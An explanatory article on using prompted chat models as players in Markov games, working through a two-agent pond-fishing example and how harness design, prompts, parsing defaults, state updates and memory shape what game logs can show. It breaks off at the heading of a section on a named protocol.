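# Running Markov games with prompted language models: how the procedure works and what its results can show

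## Markov games, policies and chat models

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents whose actions change the situation they are in. At each step, all the agents choose an action at the same time, and each receives a reward. The probabilities of the next situation depend only on the current one and the actions the agents just chose. Economists use these games to study fisheries and pricing, biologists use them to study how cooperation evolves, and computer scientists use them to train programs that have to interact with other programs.

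In the last few years, researchers have begun using chat models, which are language models such as Claude or GPT that answer messages, as players in Markov games. Instead of training a program for one game, a researcher describes the game to the model in words and asks it for a move. A separate program, the harness, builds the prompts, extracts an action from each reply, computes the next state, writes the rewards into the next prompt and keeps a log of who did what. Whether that log shows the model's strategy depends first of all on what a strategy is, and game theory has a much stricter definition than the everyday one.

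### The parts of a Markov game

A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and the agents take the actions listed in a. Agent i receives the reward rᵢ(s, a). Each agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, where the discounted return is the current reward, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on.

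A small fishing game illustrates all of this. Two agents fish one pond, which is either full or low. At each step, each agent takes a big catch or a small catch. When the pond is full, a big catch gives a reward of 3 and a small catch gives 2. When it is low, the rewards are 1 and 0. A full pond stays full after two small catches, becomes low with probability 1/2 after one big catch, and always becomes low after two. A low pond always refills if both agents take small catches and otherwise stays low. The discount factor is 0.9. Neither agent's reward depends directly on what the other takes, so they can hurt each other only by changing the state of the pond.

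The game is Markov because the pond's next state depends only on its current state and the current catches. The agents may still remember any amount of the game's history when they choose their catches.

One can read the discount factor as impatience or as the chance that the game continues after the current move. On the second reading, the pond game lasts ten steps on average. Real runs end at some point, and one play from start to end is called an episode. If the agents know which step is the last, a big catch on that step gives one unit more with no later consequences, so a sensible agent also considers how many steps remain.

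Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version had only two players, with exactly opposed interests, and, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry describes it, some chance of ending at every step. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi separately extended the theory to any finite number of players with any rewards. In 1994, Littman brought the idea into machine learning with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, objecting that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) treated every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Littman still worked only with two opposed players, and acknowledged that this leaves out cooperation. The pond example requires the general form, which allows any finite number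 of players and any rewards.

### Policies

In a plain Markov game every agent sees the state, but in the partially observed version each agent receives only an observation, its own view of the state, which may be incomplete or noisy. The agent can then base its actions only on its history, meaning its observations, actions and rewards so far.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in every situation the agent could face, including situations that never come up. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole history. Terms vary between authors. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, calls a policy "stationary" if it depends only on the state and "Markovian" if it may also depend on the step number.

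The pond has four Markov policies without randomness: always small, always big, big only when the pond is full, and big only when it is low. An agent can also use a mixed strategy, such as taking a big catch from a full pond three times in ten. Any Markov policy for the pond consists of two numbers, the probability of a big catch when the pond is full and the probability when it is low. A history-dependent policy can prescribe something different after each possible sequence of catches and pond states, and there are about 7.7 million such sequences over the first ten steps from a full pond.

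Whether a policy is Markov or history-dependent depends on what the state includes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that if the state includes the entire past, every history-dependent policy becomes a Markov policy. This helps little in practice, because the number of states explodes, but it matters for interpreting work with language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, define a policy as a map from states to action probabilities, yet their models receive prompts containing all the previous turns. Their definition therefore fits the procedure only if the past is part of the state.

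### What each policy earns

Suppose both agents always take small catches from a full pond. The pond stays full, each earns 2 per step, and the value is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If both always take big catches, each earns 3 once and then 1 forever from a low pond. The low pond is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the total is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

Now let one agent take big catches only when the pond is full, against a co-player who always takes small ones. Write F and L for the first agent's value from a full and a low pond. Half the time its big catch empties the pond, and one step of shared restraint then refills it:

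F = 3 + 0.9 × (½F + ½L)

L = 0 + 0.9 × F

Substituting the second line into the first gives F = 3 + 0.855F, so F = 3 / 0.145 = 20.69. The patient co-player earns 2 whenever the other earns 3, so it gets 2 / 0.145 = 13.79.

The same method gives the payoff for every pairing of the four policies. Each cell shows what an agent using the policy on the left earns against one using the policy at the top, starting from a full pond.

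| | Always small | Big only when low | Big only when full | Always big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 20 | 20 | 13.79 | 3.64 |
| Big only when low | 20 | 20 | 11.82 | 11.82 |
| Big only when full | 20.69 | 5.45 | 15.79 | 3 |
| Always big | 13.64 | 13.64 | 12 | 12 |

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most against given policies of its co-players. When the co-player's policy is fixed, the co-player can be treated as part of the pond, which leaves a decision problem for one agent. If the co-player's policy is Markov, some Markov policy is always a best response, however much memory the agent has. The highest number in a column of the table is therefore the most that any policy can earn against the co-player named at the top of that column.

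An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Two agents who always take small catches are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to big-only-when-full and earn 20.69 instead of 20. If both switch, each gets 15.79. The pond is a social dilemma when agents choose between these two policies, because each agent gains by acting selfishly but both do worse if both do it.

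Agents with Markov policies can avoid overfishing. When both follow big-only-when-low, a full pond stays full and each earns 20. An agent that takes a single big catch from the full pond expects only 3 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 10) = 16.5, because once the pond is low, both agents take big catches forever. Neither gains by holding back at that point, since one small catch cannot refill the pond. Following this policy is therefore an equilibrium, in which the pond's level triggers the punishment for overfishing.

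When the pond starts low, the equilibria in Markov policies fall short of the best payoff. Two agents who let the pond refill and then keep it full would earn 0.9 × 20 = 18 each, but under big-only-when-low they get 10. In the other two equilibria where both agents follow the same row of the table, each gets 14.21 if both take big catches only from a full pond, and 10 if both always take them. No equilibrium with mixing earns the pair the full 36 either, because only always-small earns that much from a low pond, and always-small is not an equilibrium in Markov policies. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found something similar in a family of resource games with a continuous stock. Markov equilibria in those games don't always involve overfishing, and in one example they involve too little fishing, but their payoffs are always below the best available.

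Exploitability, a related measure, is how much an opponent who knows a policy can gain by playing a best response to it. A policy can do well against one co-player and still be highly exploitable. Littman trained programs to play a simple grid version of soccer, and one of them won 76.3% of its games against a hand-built opponent. Littman then froze that program and trained a challenger to beat it. The program won no games against the challenger, because its play was deterministic and every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence.

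### What memory adds

Suppose both agents follow a policy with memory, taking small catches until somebody takes a big one, then big catches forever. From a full pond, following the policy is worth 20. An agent that deviates gets 3 now, and afterwards both take big catches from a pond that is full or low with equal probability, so deviating is worth 3 + 0.9 × (½ × 12 + ½ × 10) = 12.9. From a low pond, following the policy is worth 18 and deviating is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

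A player would carry out the threat, though the incentive is slight when the pond is full. Against a co-player who always takes big catches, a big catch from a full pond is worth 12 and a small one 11.9. From a low pond, the big catch is clearly better. The threat can therefore support both restraint at a full pond and the patience to let a low one refill, a combination that no pair of Markov policies could support.

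The discount factor matters as much as the memory. Repeating the calculation for other values of γ shows that the threat holds only if γ is at least about 0.62. Garrido-Merchán does the same calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. In that game, a threat to defect forever works if γ is at least 0.5, while tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and so punishes more mildly, needs at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and the discount factor at least as much as the learning method. That seems right, and it also applies to prompted models, whose instructions may or may not mention how likely another round is.

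Memory also creates a great many equilibria. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, holds that sufficiently patient agents with full memory can sustain in equilibrium almost any achievable payoffs that leave each agent better off than the worst the others could force on it. A report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of such a game therefore gives very little information.

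Different policies can even produce identical logs. For example, three pairs of agents might each start with a full pond. In the first pair, both agents always take small catches; in the second, both take big catches only when the pond is low; in the third, both use the threat. All three pairs take small catches at every step, so their logs are identical. The policies differ only in what the agents would do after a big catch or at a low pond, and neither occurs in these episodes.

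The agents can carry out the threat without seeing each other's catches, as long as they remember the pond's earlier states. Two small catches never leave the pond low, so if the pond drops to low or fails to refill, an agent that took a small catch knows that the other took a big one. A big catch from a full pond now goes unnoticed half the time, but it is still worth only 16.5 against 20. The scheme works only if nothing else can leave the pond low. If there were occasional droughts, the agents would sometimes start punishing each other when neither had taken a big catch.

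Economists have studied this contrast in a richer fishing game. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) let each agent respond to the stock of fish but not to past behaviour. Cave (1987) added policies that depend on history in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, and Amir and Nannerup (2000) compared the two versions in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*. In their model, the next stock is whatever the two agents leave, raised to a power α. Agents who see only the stock each take a share (1 − γα) / (2 − γα) of it, whereas each takes (1 − γα) / 2 under the best joint plan. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, these shares are 35.5% and 27.5%. When policies can depend on history, threats reduce the catch from the stock-only level, in some cases to that of the best joint plan.

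In their third case, agents who commit to a schedule of catches at the outset and see nothing afterwards also reach the best outcome. This is limited evidence, because the result depends on the special form of the model. In the pond, by contrast, an agent whose co-player has committed to small catches has an incentive to take a single big one, which is worth 20.1. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better-informed agents cooperate more.

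Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, simulated populations of simple strategies that remember one round, in games with a rich state and a poor one. In one game, any defection sent a pair of players to the poor state for a single round. The populations cooperated consistently if they could see the state and mostly defected if they could not. After the researchers changed one rule so that the pair could leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperated, cooperation was highest when nobody could see the state.

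### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The text this produces for one prompt is called the completion.

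Temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). Suppose the next word can only be "small" or "big", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. The probability of "small" rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at temperature 2. At temperature zero the software takes the top-scoring token, so it would pick "small" every time. The frequencies in the log therefore depend partly on the temperature, which may have been set by the user or by the provider.

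Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, sometimes at length and sometimes hidden from the user. The software samples those tokens too, and most of the randomness in the action comes from which line of reasoning the model happens to produce. Once the reasoning reaches "so I should take the small catch", the final word is close to certain. The probability shown for that word can therefore be 0.99 even if the model takes a big catch in a third of its runs. The probability that the model takes a given action is the total probability of all the completions that the harness would read as that action.

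A model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, are set in training and stay fixed while people use it. The model therefore retains nothing from step 7 when the call for step 8 arrives, unless the harness or the provider's software puts the earlier text back in. When its play changes during an episode, the cause is a change in the text it receives. This is called in-context learning, and it differs from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Piche and colleagues trained several open models on three social dilemmas with standard reinforcement learning, and the models drifted into greedy play. That habit is now stored in the weights, so it persists from one prompt to the next.

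Because the model's weights are fixed, the pond calculations matter in practice to whoever writes the harness. If every prompt gives only the rules and the pond's current state, the model can follow only a Markov policy, however capable it is. It cannot punish a big catch that it has no record of. If the prompts also include the pond's past states, the model can threaten to punish a big catch, and this allows an equilibrium worth 18 from a low pond, which Markov policies did not have.

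## How one turn is run: prompts, replies and actions

Within one step of the game, a harness may do more than ask each agent for an action. It may also ask the model for its reasoning, pass messages between the agents, and ask for comments on the outcome. In outline:

```
set up the game and give each agent an empty record
for each step:
    for each agent:
        prompt = role, rules, payoffs and goal
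                 + the agent's record + its observation as text
        get the model's reasoning and add it to the prompt     (optional)
    for each round of messages:                                (optional)
        collect a message from every agent, then deliver them all
    for each agent:
        reply  = model(prompt + question + list of legal actions)
        action = read_action(reply)
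        if there is no legal action:
            ask again, use a default, or drop the episode
    compute the rewards and the next state from all the actions
    for each agent:
        add the outcome to its record
        get the model's reflection and add it to the record    (optional)
    save every prompt, reply, action, reward and state
```

The agents act at the same time in the game, but the harness can call them one after another. The order makes no difference as long as no prompt contains an action another agent has already taken in the same step. If agent B's prompt included agent A's catch, B could base its own catch on it, which the rules of the pond game don't allow.

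### One step at the pond

Suppose the pond was full at step 3, agent A took a small catch, and the pond is now low. The prompt for step 4 begins with a system prompt, which is text that the model receives ahead of everything else and that usually stays the same for the whole episode:

> You are agent A. You and agent B fish the same pond, which is either full or low. At each step you both choose a big or a small catch at the same time. From a full pond, a big catch earns 3 points and a small one 2. From a low pond, they earn 1 and 0. A full pond stays full after two small catches, becomes low half the time after one big catch, and always becomes low after two big ones. A low pond refills only if you both take small catches. After each step, the game continues with probability 0.9. Earn as many points as you can.

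The harness then adds A's record and its current observation:

> Step 3: the pond was full. You took a small catch and earned 2 points. Step 4: the pond is low. Think through your options before you choose.

The completion might be: "The pond was full and I took a small catch, so B must have taken a big one. If we both take small catches now, the pond refills. If only I do, I earn nothing and it stays low." The harness adds this to the prompt and asks for a message to B. The model writes "Let's both take small catches so the pond refills", while the model playing B writes "I'll hold back this time." The harness delivers both messages and asks for the action:

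> Choose your catch for step 4. The legal actions are small and big. End your reply with a line containing only ACTION: and your choice.

A's reply ends with "ACTION: small". A short piece of code, the parser, finds that line and records a small catch. Suppose B's reply ends with "ACTION: big" despite its message. The game code gives A nothing and B 1 point, and leaves the pond low. Finally, the harness sends A the outcome with a prompt asking what to learn from it. The model might write, "B promised to hold back and didn't, so I should ignore its messages." If the harness keeps that sentence in A's record, A's later catches will depend on its own commentary as well as on the pond.

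This step took four calls per agent, so a ten-step episode with two agents takes 80 calls. Prompting only for actions would take 20.

### Published prompt designs

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) uses all of these stages. Its system prompt gives the model a role, the game's rules, actions and payoffs, and an outcome to aim for, such as a Nash equilibrium (the equilibrium defined earlier). In repeated games, the prompt also includes material from earlier plays. The model is then prompted in turn to think, exchange messages, choose an action and reflect on the result, and each completion stays in the context. There is a set number of message rounds, and in each one an agent can choose whether to write and to whom. The action request includes the admissible actions, a required format and another request for reasons.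 After each play of a repeated game, the model writes a short summary, which goes into its memory in place of the full text.

The model was Gemma 3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google. Huh and Mohapatra tested it as released and after fine-tuning, meaning further training of its weights, which in this case rewarded play that matched the target equilibrium. They also removed parts of the procedure to find out what each contributed:

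- In one-shot games without messages, the model as released rarely reached a Nash equilibrium. After fine-tuning it did so much more often.
- In chicken, where each player wants to stay on course while the other swerves, extra rounds of messages were not enough. The messages were coherent, but the players failed to carry them out. They converged fully only after Huh and Mohapatra had fine-tuned them and also a third model, which added statements to the players' prompts.
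- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents without memory reached the equilibrium less often than agents with it. Keeping the entire text, retrieving pieces of it and retrieving summaries all worked about equally well, and the summaries took up less room.
- In the war of attrition, two players pay a mounting cost until one of them surrenders. Here, removing either the memory or the reflection stage left the fine-tuned model doing about as well as the untrained one.

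These results support few conclusions about prompting, because the memory and reflection tests used models that were also being trained, and all of them used the same small model. In the prisoner's dilemma test, "better" meant closer to equilibrium, which is constant defection when the last round is known, so the agents that did better defected more and earned less.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a far simpler design. Each prompt consisted of the rules, the history so far and a question. Games lasted ten rounds. After each round, the harness added both players' choices and scores to the history and sent the whole text again. The basic version had no messages, no reflection and no request for reasons. The researchers called the two options F and J, because an option's name can affect the model's choice. They set the temperature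 to 0, limited the answer to one token, and recorded whichever option letter the model gave the higher probability.

This method gets a legal action from every reply, but readers can't detect a mixed strategy from the log, because an action with probability 0.51 is recorded the same way as one with probability 0.99. The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, but the prompt design is still in use. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) applied it to 25 newer models and 38 games, set the temperature to 1, and gave the models room to reason. Affonso used no system prompt and put the rules in the user message.

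*LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of seven games, divided the text differently. Its system prompt contained the role and rules, its observation prompt contained the current situation and usually the legal actions, and its action prompt specified the output format. The action prompts for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four allowed only a move, while those for poker and auctions included an instruction to think step by step. A model's scores on different games therefore partly reflect how much reasoning the prompt allowed.

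Chen and colleagues also removed the hints about positions from the two board games. Across seven models, the share of illegal moves rose by an average of 59.5 percentage points. GPT-4's share rose from 25% to 75% in Connect Four, although it made no illegal moves in tic-tac-toe with or without the hints. Newer models would surely do better, but a list of legal actions adds only one line to the prompt, and without it the game partly tests how well a model reads the board, as well as its strategy.

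### Instructions that change the game

Telling the model to play a Nash equilibrium replaces the usual goal of maximising its own return. In the pond game, this instruction doesn't determine the next catch, because always-big and big-only-when-low are both equilibria and they prescribe opposite catches when the pond is full. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction does determine the action, which is to defect. But textbooks give that answer, so a model that defects after being told to play the equilibrium may just be recalling it.

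Huh and Mohapatra told one player of the prisoner's dilemma to aim for the Nash equilibrium and the other to aim for an efficient outcome, one where neither player can do better without making the other worse off. After fine-tuning, play leaned towards mutual defection. When each player's prompt also revealed the other's goal, the pair moved to the outcome with the highest payoff for both. The payoffs were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the text about goals. Such text doesn't always change play, however. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept defecting against a co-player that had defected only once, even when they added explicit goals to the prompt.

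Telling the agents how many rounds remain makes the round number part of the state, so a Markov policy can prescribe different actions in round 2 and round 9. If the agents in the pond game are told which step is the last, a big catch from a full pond is the better choice on both that step and the one before it, whatever the co-player does. On the earlier step, the advantage is only 0.1, which an agent could easily miss.

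Affonso's prompts stated the current round and the total number of rounds. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in the last two of ten rounds, averaged over several cooperation games.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9, so they might well have looked alike if Affonso had hidden the number of rounds. These rates are rough, because the four models tested played each game only once against each co-player. Affonso suggests that Gemini was building a reputation in order to exploit it at the end. A simpler possible explanation is that it was playing the best response to tit-for-tat, one of the fixed programs that all four models faced. That response is to cooperate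 for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, compared with 30 for defecting one round sooner. By contrast, when Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, it did not change its play in the last round or respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue.

Asking a model for its reasons before it acts can also change its policy. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players gain by matching but each prefers a different option. The other player alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it correctly predicted the alternation from round 5 when asked. When the researchers had it consider the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5.

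Telling a model to think step by step has less predictable effects than giving it a specific method. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, asked an early OpenAI model for the best response in small games against an opponent they described as naive. In 35 games with simultaneous moves, it found the best response 10 times when it answered directly and 17 times when told to think step by step. In 35 games where the players moved in turn, the figures were 21 and 19. When given worked examples that went through the possible outcomes and compared their values, it got all 70 right. These examples contain the method for finding a best response, so the result reflects the model together with its instructions. A researcher who wants to know how the model plays on its own should leave them out.

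A strict output format makes replies easier to parse, but a model told to write only its move can't reason first unless it does so in hidden text. The amount of reasoning also affects whether moves are legal. In *AutoHarness* (2026), which included tests on single-player games, 81.1% of GPT-5.2's Minesweeper moves were legal at the standard setting, and all of them were legal at a higher one.

Gandhi and colleagues combined free reasoning with guaranteed legal moves. They let the model reason freely until it wrote "agent action:", after which their software allowed only tokens that formed a valid action. However, this method can record an action that the model was unlikely to choose. Suppose that after "ACTION:" a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "wait", which is not an action in the pond game, 0.06 to "small" and 0.04 to "big". If the software allows only "small" and "big", it will record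 a small catch 60% of the time, and the log will look like a mild preference for restraint. Legal moves can also be poor ones. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) reports that small models restricted to legal moves in a new strategy game made no invalid moves, but lost every game to a rule-based program and most of their games to a program that picked legal moves at random. The researchers had predicted that the models would beat random play.

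### Unreadable and illegal replies

Without such restrictions, some replies contain no action that the parser can find, or contain one that the rules forbid. *GameWorld* (2026) defines the invalid action rate as the share of proposed actions that are invalid. The rate was below 1% for every model and game in Affonso's study, but it can be far higher. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, Mistral Large 3 lost 1.1% of its trials through invalid or missing moves in the "sighted" setting and 93.8% when its observations were restricted. Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% in the sighted setting and 3.4% in the restricted one. The rate depends on the model and the observation together, so a rate measured for one combination may not hold for another.

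How the harness handles replies that the parser can't read affects the log. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions at a full pond. The parser reads 60 replies as small catches and 20 as big ones, and can't read the other 20. Perhaps the model reasons at greater length when it is leaning towards a big catch, and then runs out of tokens. A person reading those 20 replies would then judge that 15 were heading for a big catch and 5 for a small one.

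| What happens to the 20 unreadable replies | Recorded share of big catches |
|---|---|
| A person reads them | 35% |
| The harness leaves them out | 25% |
| The harness repeats the same prompt until it can read the reply | 25% on average |
| The harness records a small catch | 20% |
| The harness records a big catch | 40% |

Asking again replaces the missing choices with new draws from the same 60 to 20 split as the readable replies, rather than recovering them. If the harness also adds the failed reply and an error message to the prompt, the model is responding to a different text. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) notes that models are known to get stuck repeating moves the harness has just rejected. In the Chinese chess benchmark, rejected moves made up a third of all calls in the failed trials of one protocol.

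The poker harness in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows up to 60 attempts when a reply is empty or lacks a proper action, but it replaces an illegal action with a call if calling is legal and a fold otherwise. Turning an illegal raise into a call or a fold makes the model look more cautious, and caution is the subject of the study. When a reply contains more than the action, the parser uses the first block of structured data it finds, so if a model writes a draft action before its final one, the harness plays the draft. The harness saves the raw replies, the requested actions and all the retries, so anyone with the logs can check how much these rules affect the results.

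When a default action replaces an invalid reply, it can look like a social preference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of *MINDGAMES* (2026), the harness replaces every invalid reply with "cooperate", so the paper lists no failures for that game, and a model that never gave a valid reply would be recorded as always cooperating. In the war of attrition, Huh and Mohapatra used "continue" as the default, and they acknowledge that this led to more mutual surrenders at the final step, where the game forced both players to stop. Fine-tuning reduced mutual surrenders to zero, but it also rewarded correct formatting, so some of the apparent improvement in strategy may come from fewer errors.

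Defaults also change the state that every agent must respond to. Suppose both agents at the pond always choose small catches, but 5% of each agent's replies are unreadable and the harness records those as big catches. A full pond then has a 5% chance of dropping to low at each step, so it drops at least once in 40% of ten-step episodes. A parsing error, like an occasional drought, can therefore lead agents to punish each other even though neither chose to overfish.

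Dropping every episode that contains an unreadable reply avoids inventing actions but changes the mix of episodes that remain. Suppose 2% of replies are unreadable when the pond is full and 10% when it is low, perhaps because a low pond calls for longer reasoning. Half of the ten-step episodes keep the pond full. The other half are overfished, with the pond full for two steps and low for eight. With two agents, the chance that every reply is readable is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, for a full-pond episode and 0.98⁴ × 0.9¹⁶, or 17%, for an overfished one. Only 20% of the remaining episodes are therefore overfished, compared with 50% of all episodes. Long games are especially likely to be dropped because each extra call can fail, and *GameWorld* found that weaker models are also more likely to forget which actions are available as the context grows.

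Some benchmarks keep failed episodes and penalise them. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which measures social behaviour in games, scores an episode zero if actions are missing or invalid, and most other games in *MINDGAMES* end in a loss after one or two invalid actions. This is reasonable for ranking models by usefulness, since a model that can't submit a valid move is less useful, but it is a poor way to study a policy because a low score could reflect either formatting errors or bad choices.

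The best protection is to save the raw replies, report the invalid rate separately for each state, and repeat the analysis with the extreme defaults. In the example of 100 decisions, the share of big catches is between 20% and 40%, however one interprets the unreadable replies. If only one reply in 100 were unreadable, the range would be one percentage point wide.

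## Updating the state and each agent's record of play

Once the harness has an action from every agent, it computes what happens and selects what to show each agent. The word "state" can mean three things. The true state is the information in the game program that, together with the actions, determines what can happen next. In the pond game, that is only whether the pond is full or low. The observation is the text about the current situation that the harness writes for one agent. The record is whatever that agent's prompt contains about earlier steps.

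The program can hold facts that no agent sees. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents choose in each period whether to attack, and the code ends every game after at most ten periods. The prompts give the number of the current period but not the limit, so the agents cannot plan for a known last period.

Leaving a fact out of the observation may not be enough to hide it. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence "the pond is low" from the prompts to keep the agents from knowing the pond's level. If the harness still reports points, the agents can work out the level, because the four possible rewards are all different and each one reveals whether the pond was full or low when the agent fished.

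### A correct update

The harness should do the following at each step:

1. Collect an action from every agent before showing any of them to anyone.
2. Look up the rewards for those actions in the old state.
3. Apply the transition rule to the old state and the actions, and draw any chance event in code.
4. Write a separate observation for each agent and add the outcome to its record.

Suppose the pond is full, A takes a small catch and B takes a big one. Under the rule, the pond then becomes low with probability 1/2, so the harness draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.31, and sets the pond to low. A receives 2 points and B receives 3, because the pond was full when they fished. If the harness saves the draw, the researcher can reuse it later with another pair of models.

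A harness that updates the pond before looking up the rewards uses the wrong row of the payoff table. A lone big catch from a full pond would then earn 3 if the pond stayed full and 1 if it didn't, which averages 2, the same as a small catch earns when both agents take small catches. Under the correct rewards, an agent whose co-player always takes small catches can earn 20.69 by taking big ones from a full pond, compared with 20 by taking small ones. Under the faulty rewards it earns exactly 20 either way, so it no longer has the incentive to overfish that the prompt describes.

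### Simultaneous moves and information leaks

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a harness can call agents one after another and still keep their moves simultaneous. The first agent writes a message, which the harness puts in a buffer. The second agent then writes its message, seeing only the history up to the end of the previous round, and the harness delivers both messages after that. It collects the two actions in the same way, hiding each agent's action from the other.

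Running both agents in one shared conversation is an easy mistake to make. A's reply then appears above B's prompt, so B can read A's catch before choosing its own. With the same advantage in rock-paper-scissors, B could win every round, but the effect is less obvious in the pond game.

Suppose the pond is low and both agents follow big-only-when-low. In the original game, neither had a reason to start refilling it. In the shared conversation, A can take a small catch first, and B can then refill the pond by doing the same. Refilling the pond is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to B, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for a big catch, so B should take a small catch too. A should expect this and therefore take a small catch first.

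A low pond then no longer lasts long enough to deter agents from taking a big catch from a full one. With a low pond worth 18 instead of 10, a single big catch from a full pond is worth 3 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 18) = 20.1, slightly more than the 20 for restraint. The leak therefore makes a low pond easier to refill and a full pond harder to maintain. A researcher who saw the models refill the pond might attribute this to trust or patience, when the cause was the order of the calls.

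Some researchers use sequential play deliberately. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of corrupted communication, agents play a stag hunt, where hunting the stag gives the highest reward if enough others join and hunting a hare is safe. The agents report in a fixed order, and each sees the reports already made in that round, including a confidence score and a one-sentence justification. Sequential play is legitimate, but the equilibria of the simultaneous stag hunt don't apply to it.

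A shared conversation also exposes private reasoning. If A writes "I'll hold back twice and then see whether I can get away with a big catch", B can read the plan. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) runs each agent in an isolated session, so no agent can see another's reasoning, prompt history or private valuations. A central program prompts each agent for its action and computes the outcome once it has them all.

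*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses this separation as an experimental tool. Each prompt contains the agent's own history and a block listing the past actions of the agents the network lets it observe. If the network has no links, the block reads "No additional information is available." Since nothing else in the prompt concerns the other agents, a difference in play between networks must come from that block or from chance.

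One can test a harness for leaks by replacing A with a program that chooses catches at random. B's catches may depend on A's earlier catches, but they should be unrelated to A's catch in the same step.

### Ways to carry the past forward

The simplest record is a full transcript. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), every action prompt contains all four players' messages and actions from all previous rounds. A full transcript omits nothing, but it gets long. If each step adds 200 tokens, the prompt reaches 80,000 tokens by step 400, and the model has processed about 16 million tokens in total for one agent.

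A transcript may or may not include the model's own earlier replies, and this affects whether its plans carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the model decides at step 2 to take small catches until step 6 and then test B. If the record contains only the catches, the model has to come up with the same plan again at step 3. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varied how the prompts presented the past in routing games with 18 agents over 40 rounds, and some versions included the model's replies.

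A sliding window keeps only the most recent steps. The agents in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) play a prisoner's dilemma on a social network, and their prompts contain only their neighbours' actions and payoffs from the previous round. A window this short can still support long punishments. At the pond, an agent can carry out a threat to take big catches forever with one step of memory, provided that step includes both agents' catches. Once the punishment is under way, both agents take big catches at every step, so the agent always sees two big catches in the previous step and continues.

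If the window contains only the co-player's catch, the same threat no longer works. Suppose both agents answer a big catch with a big one and a small catch with a small one, and B takes a big catch while A takes a small one. At the next step A takes a big catch and B takes a small one, and they swap roles at every step after that. The log would look as if they had agreed to take turns, although neither agent was following a rule to do so.

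Retrieval lets an agent draw on a longer history without a longer prompt. Huh and Mohapatra retrieve their players' summaries and insert those most relevant to the current prompt. Each player has its own database, and tags separate the games running in parallel, so A can't retrieve B's memories or events from another game. The search is the weak point, because a big catch from fifty steps ago can affect play only if the search returns it.

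The harness can also log totals, such as "B has taken 4 big catches in 11 steps at a full pond". Code rarely gets such totals wrong, but the researcher chooses what to count, and that choice may suggest a strategy to the agent. For example, an agent that sees how often B takes big catches has been given part of a model of its opponent.

Finally, the model can write notes. These can hold plans and conclusions that no counter would capture, but they also preserve mistakes. For example, A might see a big catch that was only the default for B's unreadable reply, and write a note not to trust B. That error will affect A's play for as long as the note is kept, even after the original step has dropped out of the window.

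### The OpenSocialJax protocol

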